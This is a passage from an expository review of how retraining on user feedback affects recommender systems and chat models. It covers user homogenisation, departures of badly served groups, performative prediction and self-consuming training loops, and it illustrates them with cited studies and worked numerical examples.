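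The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list. The popularity recommender gave everyone the same list, with the most-chosen items at the top. Content filtering matched the labels on items to each user's past choices, and social filtering favoured what a user's contacts had chosen. Matrix factorisation inferred a few hidden traits that explained who had chosen what. The other two, included for comparison, were a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true tastes, which no real platform knows.

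To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the person the recommender identified as most similar. They calculated the pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both people had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is healthy because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

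In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. Users became slightly too similar, but the effect soon faded. In the other, they retrained before each of the last 90 rounds. Every recommender except the random one then made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. When the researchers paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender made them most alike. Content filtering had the smallest effect, but still made them more alike than the ideal recommender did.

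Some users lost more than others. With every recommender, the users who fared worst compared with the ideal generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. This correlation doesn't prove that the overlap caused the loss, but it is what one would expect if the recommender described people by a few common traits. Someone with unusual tastes fits such a description badly and gets recommendations that suit the neighbour. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss these differences between users.

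All 100 users stayed until the end of the simulation, and their tastes did not change. With no composition shift or preference shift, exposure alone changed the signals.

### Broader individuals, narrower crowd

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a customer had a set probability, called the adoption rate, of picking one of the recommender's 20 suggestions. Otherwise the customer chose from popular products, personal favourites and a few unfamiliar products.

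At higher adoption rates, each customer's purchases were spread more evenly across products, but for most algorithms the customers' combined purchases were more concentrated on a few products. An example shows how both can happen. Four people make four purchases each, first without recommendations and then from a shop that recommends the same four products to everyone.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
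|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 tea, 1 honey | 1 each of tea, coffee, rice, soap |
| Ben | 3 coffee, 1 sugar | 1 each of tea, coffee, rice, soap |
| Chloe | 3 rice, 1 beans | 1 each of tea, coffee, rice, soap |
| Dan | 3 soap, 1 sponges | 1 each of tea, coffee, rice, soap |
| Different products per person | 2 | 4 |
| Different products sold | 8 | 4 |

Each person now buys twice as many kinds of product, but the shop sells half as many kinds. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when one product accounts for nearly all of them. In the example, each person's coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0, while the coefficient for the shop's eight products rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had already described in theory how recommenders can lead each person to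 new products but often lead everyone to the same ones.

Whether retraining on one's own users made them more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products. At full adoption, it reduced the diversity of total purchases by 28% and more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, left total diversity about the same and reduced overlap by a third.

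The rise in individual diversity means less than it seems to, because the individual coefficient covers only products that the person has bought. Someone who alternates between two products scores as perfectly diverse. A follow-up paper, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening records from the music site Last.fm. With one algorithm, people mostly spread their listening more evenly over music they already knew, and artists ended up with almost exactly the same numbers of listeners as before.

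In the follow-up, individual diversity at the end of the two simulated years was generally higher at high adoption rates than at low ones. Within each simulation, however, it fell steadily from month to month. This happened at every adoption rate tested, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume, but the decline at zero adoption means that at least some of the narrowing must come from the simulated customers themselves, who drew 40% of the options for their own choices from past favourites.

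### Whether feedback is to blame

Krauth and colleagues developed a correction called CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops). It gives a rating more weight the less likely the system was to recommend that item to that user. If the system had a 90% chance of recommending one film and a 10% chance of recommending another, a rating of the second counts nine times as much. The weighted data then resemble what the system would have collected by recommending at random, without users having to receive random recommendations.

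This weighting fails for items that had no chance of appearing, because it would mean dividing by zero. The problem is common, since many systems never recommend an item to the same person twice. CAFL instead uses the person's rating from a round in which the item could appear. The basic version assumes that the person's opinion hasn't changed since then. Krauth and colleagues note that developers could account for changing tastes by including time in the model of users' preferences.

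The researchers tested CAFL in two simulations, one built from real film ratings and the other a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. They compared it with the same algorithm retrained in the usual way, and with a version that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. This last version still made sensible recommendations, but these didn't affect the data it learned from. CAFL predicted users' ratings better than ordinary retraining in both simulations, though the version trained on randomly chosen items usually did better still.

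The results for homogeneity were less expected. In the film simulation, ordinary retraining made people's recommendations more alike than learning from random data did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, learning from random data and CAFL both made people's recommendations *more* alike than ordinary retraining did. Feedback couldn't have caused the similarity there and may even have reduced it. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's design and the amount of data sometimes matter more than feedback. Matrix factorisation, which they used throughout, describes everyone by a few traits and so may treat different people alike whatever data it learns from.

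The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Chaney and colleagues compared users' choices with an ideal, which shows that users were too similar but not why. Their frequently retrained recommenders also had more recent data than those trained once, so feedback wasn't the only difference. Krauth and colleagues isolated feedback, but measured what the system recommended, not what people chose. A developer who sees users becoming more alike would need to isolate feedback in the same way before concluding that it was the cause.

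### Evidence from real platforms

Field experiments support the pattern in the shop example. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer with over 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations made total sales less diverse than having no recommendations. Individual customers could still buy a wider range of products, but similar customers explored the same new ones, so total diversity fell. Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular products rose more, so niche products lost market share.

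An experiment at Spotify had the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) gave one group of users podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and gave the other group podcasts popular among people of similar demographics. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90% and the diversity of streams across all users by 5.96%, but reduced the diversity of the average user's streams by 11.51%. The results probably conflict largely because the retailer's recommendations were compared with unaided shopping, whereas Spotify's personalised ones were compared with lists that many people shared.

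Neither experiment tested what happens when a system retrains on the behaviour it has caused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) came closer. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a week-long campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each person had received one.

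The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign instead of falling, and eight weeks after the campaign it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Over those eight weeks, the share of videos about games in these users' feeds was about 4% larger than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was about 2% smaller.

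Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it rarely got the clicks that would have corrected the mistake. In their account, the brief campaign supplied those clicks, and the recommender adjusted.

Random assignment shows that the campaign had lasting effects. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers observed people's feeds but not the changes inside the recommender. People who had started staying up later might also have chosen different videos themselves. The experiment could detect only what the recommender learned about the treated users in particular, because anything it learned about users in general would have affected both groups' feeds.

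In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided a similar problem at a large short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group of users saw only its own group of videos, so changes in one group couldn't affect the other. One group's recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. In that group, 119% more videos received over 100 positive responses within a week, counting only responses after the extra exposure had ended. The gap then widened as creators in that group made more videos that found an audience. Simulations in which new items arrive at a fixed rate leave out this response from creators.

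These experiments confirm that recommendations can widen the range of items each person consumes while narrowing the range consumed across all users, and that past exposure can have lasting effects. They don't confirm Chaney and colleagues' finding that similarity grows with repeated retraining, because none of them varied how often the system retrained. To test for a feedback loop, a chat developer would need to divide users into two groups, as Su and colleagues did, and train a separate model for each over several rounds, using only that group's signals. In an ordinary A/B test, signals from both groups can end up in the training data for the next shared model.

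### What carries over to language models

A recommender picks from existing items, whereas a language model writes something new each time. Results about the market share of particular items therefore have no direct equivalent, and whether generated text loses variety over many rounds is a separate question. But the effect of exposure still applies to styles, since users can seldom approve of a style that the model rarely uses. The effect could even be stronger for language models, because a reward model generalises. Buying coffee mostly leads a recommender to promote coffee and related products, but rewarding heart reactions made Meta's assistant more cheerful for everyone.

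Most recommenders give each person a different list, but a chat model has one default character that all its users share. Of the systems Chaney and colleagues studied, the popularity recommender is the most similar to a chat model, and it made randomly paired users most alike. The comparison is loose, because the simulated users could still choose from the shared list, while a chat user usually gets a single answer. If everyone already gets the same default, retraining can't make it more uniform across users. It can only move the default closer to some users' tastes and further from others'. The finding that users grew more similar therefore doesn't apply directly to chat models, but the finding that losses were uneven does. People far from the average taste can be badly served even when average approval is high, which for a chat model is misrepresentation.

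Assistants become more like personalised recommenders when they have memory features or respond differently to different kinds of user. The result about nearest neighbours is then relevant, because a model that distinguishes only a few types of user may give an unusual person the manner that suits the nearest type. If the Spotify result also carries over, personalisation would increase the variety of styles across users but reduce the variety each user sees.

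Chat developers release new models less often than many recommenders retrain, but Meta's chat characters had eight new versions in about nine months after their public launch, close to the monthly retraining that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated. They leave the frequency of retraining to future work, so their results don't show whether releasing less often would help. Staff can reject a bad version before its release, which no one in these simulations could do.

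Chaney and colleagues found that the effect of a single round of training fades, but this probably doesn't apply to chat models. The users in their study couldn't choose the same item twice, so they worked their way down a list that became outdated as new items arrived. A chat model's users, by contrast, get the same default manner in every conversation until the next release.

Correcting for exposure is harder with a language model than with a recommender. CAFL needs the probability that the system would show each item, which a recommender can record. A language model assigns a probability to every answer, but usually one too small to use as a weight. If each word of a 200-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about one in 10^60. Dividing by such small numbers would let a few unusual answers outweigh all the rest. A developer might estimate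 probabilities for whole styles instead, but a style the model never uses would have a probability of zero, and no weighting could reveal what users think of it.

Chat users can ask for what they haven't been offered, unlike film watchers who only rate what they are shown. Someone who tells a wordy assistant to be brief reveals a preference that choosing between two wordy answers could not. If developers train on such requests, what users have already been shown should influence a chat model less than it influences a recommender. Testing is still biased, however, because a developer who scores a new model by its likeness to old answers that users approved of will favour a model that resembles the old one.

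Finally, the simulated recommenders learned only from users' choices, while chat developers combine several rewards. Real recommenders also combine signals, and Luo and colleagues describe a ranking score based on predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect the platform's business goals. But those are all forms of user behaviour, whereas rewards for correct or safe answers can pull a chat model away from what users choose. The strength of the simulated effects therefore doesn't carry over to chat models, though their direction might. A reward for correctness restrains only the traits it measures, and a warm answer and a dry one can be equally correct. The recommender results are therefore most likely to apply to tone, where other rewards may do little to counter users' feedback.

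## When badly served users leave

No users left during the recommender simulations. Real users can quit, and a model's next version then learns only from the people who remain. This is the composition shift in premise 4 of the argument for a loop. If the people a model serves badly leave faster than others, each training round should move its character further from what they wanted and drive out more of them. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this should happen, but there is much less evidence that it happens to chat assistants.

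### A rule for who stays

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had in mind products such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents. Their rule for the size of each group of users is

next size = current size × retention rate + newcomers.

The retention rate is the fraction of the group that stays. It falls as the group's loss rises, where loss measures how badly the model serves the group. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss of the users who remain.

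Suppose an assistant has 600 users who like chatty replies and 400 who like terse ones, and 100 newcomers of each kind arrive every round. Let *c* be the assistant's chattiness, from 0 to 1. The chatty group's loss is (1 − *c*)² and the terse group's is *c*². The average loss is lowest when *c* equals the chatty group's share of the users, so training initially sets *c* to 0.6. If retention is one minus the loss, 84% of the chatty group and 64% of the terse group stay. Adding the newcomers gives 604 chatty users and 356 terse ones, and the developer retrains.

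| Round | Chatty users | Terse users | Chatty share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 60.0% | 0.240 |
| 1 | 604 | 356 | 62.9% | 0.233 |
| 2 | 621 | 315 | 66.3% | 0.223 |
| 3 | 651 | 276 | 70.2% | 0.209 |

The average loss falls every round because the worst-served users keep leaving. A developer who tracked only current users' satisfaction would see steady improvement, even as the terse group's loss rose from 0.36 to 0.49. Over many more rounds, the chatty users' share slowly approaches 100%. The terse group shrinks to little more than its latest 100 newcomers, nearly all of whom leave after one round.

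An even split would last in principle, but it is unstable. With 400 users in each group, *c* is 0.5, and each group loses a quarter of its members and gains 100 newcomers. If chance gives the chatty group 401 users and the other 399, the chatty group's lead grows by about a quarter each round, and after some twenty rounds the split is 60% to 40%. Chance could equally have given the other group the lead.

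The example assumes that training follows the users' tastes in proportion. Training can also exaggerate the majority's tastes, for example when the penalty for diverging from the reference model is weak. If a 60% majority made the assistant completely chatty, every terse user would leave, and the chatty share would jump to 87.5% in one round. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a case like this, in which the model with the lowest average loss is the majority's favourite. They conclude that no retention rule of the kind they study could make the even split stable.

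### Simulated points and hired typists

In their own simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a program to sort points into two classes. They started with two groups of 1,000 users and added 1,000 newcomers to each group every round. The share of each group's users who stayed equalled the program's accuracy for that group. One sorting rule worked well for both groups, but the ideal rule for either group was right only half the time for the other. The program began with similar, high accuracy for both. One group then lost a few users through random fluctuations, and retraining began to favour the other. On most runs, accuracy for the smaller group dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. That would take 25 years for a developer who released a new version every month, but the drop would come sooner if one group started out larger.

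They also ran an experiment with people, using a keyboard that suggests the next word. They trained the suggestions on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 paid online workers then retyped ten tweets, either in that dialect or in standard American English, and answered whether they would keep using the system. The researchers applied their retention rule to the answers. With ordinary training, about 70% of the people typing African-American English would have stayed. A different training method, which protects badly served groups, raised this to 85% but slightly lowered retention among people typing standard English.

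The workers retyped text in the dialect the researchers assigned them, regardless of what they spoke at home, and saying they would keep using the keyboard didn't commit them to doing so. The study supports the link between poor service and a wish to leave. The later rounds, in which the user base changes and the keyboard gets worse, were only simulated.

### Protecting the worst-served group

If the developer knew who belonged to which group, it could minimise the loss of whichever group fared worst. In the chatty and terse example, that would mean setting *c* to 0.5 whatever the groups' sizes, and the user base would drift back to an even split. With a 60 to 40 split, this raises the average loss only from 0.24 to 0.25. With a 90 to 10 split, it raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25, and nearly everyone gets an assistant they like less.

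Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to, so Hashimoto and colleagues' method, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't rely on group labels. It minimises the worst average loss that could result from reweighting the data within set limits. Training ignores every example with a loss below some threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount above it, so the worst-served people count most. If each group makes up at least a known minimum share of the data, the method limits how high any group's average loss can be. In the simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80% when ordinary training let one group's accuracy collapse.

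The method can't distinguish a neglected minority from a few vandals, since both have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues leave this problem open. It would cause trouble for a chat developer, because users who press thumbs-down whenever the assistant refuses to help with something dangerous would also look badly served. The method also can't give extra weight to users who have already left.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied when a gap between two groups keeps growing until one of them may disappear. Their condition is that retraining raises a group's retention and lowers the other's whenever that group's share rises. If the groups' starting sizes are proportional to their numbers of newcomers, and both groups are growing, then any initial difference in retention widens in every later round.

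When retention rates settle and both groups gain equal numbers of newcomers, the ratio of their final sizes is the inverse of the ratio of their leaving rates. If an assistant keeps 95% of one group each round and 90% of the other, the first group ends up twice as large, even though few developers would notice a five-point difference in retention. The smaller group's share falls almost to zero only if the favoured group stops leaving almost entirely.

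Zhang and colleagues found that several standard fairness rules did not stop the gap from growing. One such rule requires a program that approves or rejects people to approve the same fraction of each group. In some simulations with these rules, one group ended up dominating even though the other had more newcomers. Equalising the groups' losses did work, because loss was what drove people away. To apply this, a developer would have to know why its users leave, since making the assistant terser wouldn't keep terse users who were leaving over the price.

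### Whether retraining settles

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. Their main result is that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

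Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers depend on the loss function. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. For squared losses like those in the chatty and terse example, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1.

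Suppose a developer makes an assistant 10 points chattier, and this makes the average taste of its users 5 points chattier. Retraining then adds 5 points, the next round adds 2.5, and the total change approaches 20 points. If the first change had moved the users' average taste by 12 points, each step would have been larger than the last. Steps also grow in the chatty and terse example near an even split, where making the assistant one point chattier raises the chatty share of users by about two points once the user base adjusts.

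Retraining that fails to settle can swing a model back and forth between two extremes forever, rather than pushing it further and further in one direction. Perdomo and colleagues give examples of this. A chat developer could get a similar result if each version annoyed the people it neglected so much that their complaints dominated the next round.

The theorem guarantees little about real chat models. It assumes that a given model always produces the same data, but people who left because of one version may not return when the developer restores the previous one. It also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks generally don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that if any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining isn't guaranteed to settle, though it still might.

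Retraining settles more easily when some of the data come from people who never leave. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the case in which a fraction α of the data doesn't depend on the model. The limit on ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β), so if half the data don't depend on the model, users can react twice as strongly before retraining becomes unstable. In the chatty and terse example, the even split becomes stable once more than half the signals come from, say, paid raters with evenly divided tastes. Raters with lopsided tastes would bring their own bias, but departures wouldn't make that bias grow.

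Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case that meets the condition for settling, yet the only stable model is the worst one available. Retraining stops there because no other model would do better on the data this one produces, although a different model would have produced better data. Likewise, an assistant that had lost all its terse users would look ideal to a developer who judged it by the chatty users who remained.

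### Imposed departures in a language model

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated the effect of a shrinking user group on language models. They trained a model, had it respond to a set of prompts, and trained the next generation on those responses. In each generation, they took a smaller share of the prompts from one of two groups, as if its members were leaving. The groups were kinds of text rather than real users, and the researchers fixed their shares in advance because they had no data from a live product. The experiment therefore tests how a change in the groups' shares affects a model, but can't show whether a model's behaviour causes such a change.

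In the main task, models continued American news articles. The researchers treated left-leaning articles as the disadvantaged group and cut that group's share from 40% to 22% over three generations, though the paper's text and its data table disagree about which side had more articles at the start. The bias score was the fraction of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning, given equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles to continue, so a neutral model would score about 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the scores were:

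| Training text | First model | Third generation, training the latest model further | Third generation, restarting from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.609 |
| Written by the previous model | 0.559 | 0.714 | 0.649 |

The disadvantaged group shrank by the same amount in both rows, so its departure can't explain the difference between them. With human-written articles, the score rose by only four or five points. Most of the increase to 0.714 came from training on the model's own text, a separate loop that can run without anyone leaving. A control experiment on an older model, Llama 2 7B, is consistent with this. The score rose from 0.580 to 0.740 when the group shrank and to 0.746 when its share stayed fixed.

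The effect of departures was clearer in a second task. Wang and colleagues cut the share of creative-writing prompts from 20% to zero over five generations, and the models' preference for non-creative answers grew faster than in a loop that reused the same prompts. But the raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers rescaled them, which makes the changes look larger than they were.

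In the third task, the two groups were easy school mathematics problems and hard olympiad problems. As the hard problems became rarer, the gap in accuracy between the groups shrank, but the models got worse at mathematics overall. A developer who tracked only the gap would have thought the models were improving.

To reduce bias, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt, kept the best and took more of them from the shrinking group. In the news task, where they scored answers for fluency and for similarity to the article's real continuation, this method reduced bias more than the four alternatives they tried. In the creative-writing task, keeping all the earlier training data worked better. A chat developer would struggle to copy the method, because a chat has no correct continuation to compare answers with and a group that has left sends no new prompts.

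These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In a preliminary test with direct preference optimisation, which is closer to how developers shape character, the news bias didn't increase. It went from 0.631 to 0.613 over three generations as the group shrank, even though the researchers chose the preferred answers only for quality.

### Reasons to stay

People put up with assistants that irritate them. The assistant may be the best at their work, cheap, or familiar. If an assistant's manner has little effect on whether people stay, badly served groups should leave only slightly faster than others.

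In the chatty and terse example, that alone would slow the loop without stopping it. If users were ten times less sensitive to the assistant's manner, a small chatty lead would grow by 2.5% a round instead of 25%. What can stop the loop is people leaving for unrelated reasons, as long as an even mix of newcomers replaces them. Suppose that, in addition to the original departures over manner, a fixed fraction of both groups leaves each round because of a new job or a lapsed subscription. Starting from 60 to 40, the chatty group's share eventually settles as follows:

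| Leaving for unrelated reasons each round | Chatty group's eventual share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 30% | 50% |

The even split becomes stable when, at that split, more users would leave for unrelated reasons than because of the assistant's manner. With the original sensitivity, over 25% of users would have to leave for unrelated reasons each round. If users are ten times less sensitive, 3% is enough. Habit and ordinary turnover together could therefore prevent a loop that neither would prevent alone. But this only works if the newcomers are evenly mixed. If chatty users mostly recruit chatty friends, turnover will help preserve the skew.

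Rapid growth also hides the effect for a while. If 1,000 newcomers of each kind had joined the original 600 and 400 every round, the chatty share would have dropped to 54.5% and then 53.8% before climbing again. This may partly explain why ChatGPT's mostly male early user base didn't last, and it makes a product's years of fast growth a poor test of premise 4.

Meta's randomised tests of its chat characters showed that models affect how much people use a product, though the versions tested differed in many ways besides manner.

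Users also have easy access to alternatives. Of the 237 people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% used at least two chat models and 52.9% used at least three. Among those asked about switching, 14 of 45 Claude users had switched from another product, compared with 12 of 139 ChatGPT users. The sample was small, and respondents were more technical than the public, so these figures probably overstate how readily most people switch.

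Someone who uses several assistants can stop using one of them for a single purpose. A programmer might keep using one assistant for code but have personal conversations with another that has a kinder manner. The first assistant's developer would still count the programmer as a user but would no longer learn what manner they like in personal conversations. The signals the developer receives from its user base would therefore change even though no one had closed an account.

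Many apps also use several models at once, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which examined OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps buy access to models. New models there gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some mainly took demand from rivals, while others mainly attracted new users. Software companies choose models for different reasons than people looking for someone to talk to, but if chat users behave similarly, a release could change the user base in a few weeks, well before the next training round.

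### Where the leavers go

So far, the example has left out what happens to terse users after they leave. In a market, they can move to a terser assistant, which then learns from them and suits them even better. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied groups of users that move towards whichever provider serves them best while each provider retrains on the users it has. They proved that in the stable outcomes, each group uses a single provider. Under mild assumptions, one of those outcomes has the lowest possible total loss.

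In the example, one assistant could become completely chatty and another completely terse, and both groups would have a loss of zero. A single assistant that treated the groups equally would give each a loss of 0.25. So drift that looks like a failure in one company's data can leave users better off overall. But if either developer's target population is all adults, its assistant doesn't reflect the tastes of a large group.

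Dean and colleagues' users care only about quality. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, add habit and brand loyalty. In their model, a user picks a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise picks whichever provider serves them best. They proved that when τ is at least one half, a provider can end up fitting its loyal users perfectly while serving the whole population arbitrarily badly, even when a single model could have served everyone well. They call this the "overspecialization trap". The provider can't learn to serve people who never use it, and those people have no reason to start using it.

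Habit therefore slows the departure of badly served users, but it can also tie a developer to the tastes of its regulars. Narang and colleagues suggest that providers train partly on their rivals' answers, which contain information about users the providers don't have. They proved that this limits the damage if those answers are informative enough, for instance when one rival is a known market leader with a good model. It also closed the performance gap in experiments based on film ratings, census records and product reviews. The proofs cover much simpler models than chat assistants. If chat developers did the same, their assistants' characters would probably become more alike, leaving people with unusual tastes fewer alternatives.

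The best recent evidence of sorting comes from politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 American adults choose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one had left-leaning instructions and news sources and the other had right-leaning ones. Participants saw example outlets for each. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. If liberals and conservatives were equally numerous, the right-leaning bot would have about six conservative users for every liberal one. A developer who trained on data from those users would start with a heavily conservative sample before the bot had answered anything.

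These participants chose before trying either bot, so they weren't reacting to bad service. In a companion experiment, 412 people had to use both, and bots from the other side of politics changed their trust in headlines nearly as much as bots from their own side. People may therefore choose a product by its label even when either product would serve them about equally well, and making answers more even-handed might not bring back those who leave.

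Similar sorting occurs outside the laboratory. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate overall, so a survey of AI use would miss this difference. However, Grok has a public reputation as the conservative option, so people may have chosen it without comparing its answers with Perplexity's.

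Neither study observed a chatbot changing its manner and losing the people who disliked the change, which is what premise 4 requires. A developer could test this by giving a random half of its users a chattier version and comparing how many people from each group leave. Meta tested its chat characters this way, but the published averages don't show which kinds of people left.

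## How repeated training rounds narrow a model's output

A model can lose variety over several training rounds even if no user leaves and nobody's tastes change. People pick the answers they like, the developer trains the next model on those answers, and people then choose among answers that already lean toward their tastes. Mathematicians have proved where simplified versions of this process end, and researchers have run it on small image and text models. There is much less evidence from real chat users, and it concerns what people type rather than how the model answers.

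### Picking favourites, round after round

The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the Midjourney output that users selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when models are repeatedly trained on output filtered this way.

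In their theory, a model produces *K* candidates, a user chooses one, and the next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. The user follows the Bradley–Terry rule extended to *K* options, so the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is its reward. As *K* grows, the new probability of an output *x* approaches

old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)) / (average of exp(*r*) over the old model's outputs).

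Suppose an assistant is equally likely to answer warmly or tersely, and users who see one answer of each kind choose the warm one 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln 1.5, and with very many candidates each round multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 1.5. With only two candidates the change is slower, because users have a real choice only when the two answers differ in style. The assistant's share of warm answers grows as follows:

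| Rounds | Two candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 98% |

The figures in the last column also describe a single round of reinforcement learning as the penalty weakens. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, with very many candidates, *t* rounds of choosing and imitating produce the same model as one round with β = 1/*t*. A developer who avoids setting β to 0.1 for fear of preference collapse can therefore end up with the same model after ten mild rounds.

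The users in this example prefer warmth by 60 to 40 in every round, but the model's share of warm answers keeps rising past 60% until terse answers have almost disappeared. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(*r*) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model improves fastest when its answers differ most in how much users like them, and stops improving once users like all the remaining answers equally.

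In the proof, repeated training preserves variety that users don't care about. The final model keeps the original proportions among its highest-scoring outputs, so an assistant could end up always warm and still vary its examples and jokes. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution exactly. With a finite sample, rare outputs can be missing from the training data by chance, and the next model can't learn them.

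An experiment with images showed that output can also narrow in a direction nobody intended. The researchers used a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round it made 50,000 images, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them for training. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class for each picture. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew more uneven over the rounds. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye from users' heart reactions in a similar way.

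The compounding depends on each model building on the one before. If a developer instead restarts from the same early checkpoint every round and trains a new reward model on users' comparisons, the estimated reward gap stays at ln 1.5 and the chat model turns out the same each time. The gap stays constant because it depends on how often users prefer warmth when they compare the two styles, not on how common warm answers have become. Meta's chat characters restart in this way but also learn to imitate selected replies from earlier versions, so compounding can still occur.

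### What real data can prevent

Developers rarely train only on their own model's output. Ferbach and colleagues also studied a mixture in which part of the training data comes from a fixed reference, such as text written by people. If the reference is half warm and half terse, and users choose among very many candidates as before, the formula gives these eventual shares of warm answers:

| Reference data in each round | Warm answers eventually |
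|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% |

Mixing in a little real data keeps terse answers from disappearing completely but leaves most of the tilt away from them. The researchers proved that the average of exp(*r*) stays above its level in the reference data. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference, but only if reference data make up more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the mixture, where *K* is the number of candidates. This is over half for two candidates and over three quarters for four. When they repeated the confidence experiment with real photographs as two thirds of the mixture, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

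Real data correct a model much more effectively when nobody selects among its outputs. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that when a language model trains on a mixture of real text and its predecessor's unselected text, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real text by the synthetic share of the data. Suppose a model is warm 90% of the time, real text is warm half the time, and nine tenths of the training data are synthetic. The gap falls from 40 points to 14 after ten rounds and to 4 after twenty-two, and keeps falling towards zero. If users pick their favourite outputs instead, the same tenth of real data leaves the model permanently 87% warm.

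Keeping old synthetic data makes the recovery much slower. If a developer adds every round's data to a growing pool, and a tenth of each addition is real data, the gap after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to *t*^(−0.1). Halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping old data, but their pool held judgments from a labeller with a fixed taste, while Hardt's pool holds text that repeats an earlier model's bias.

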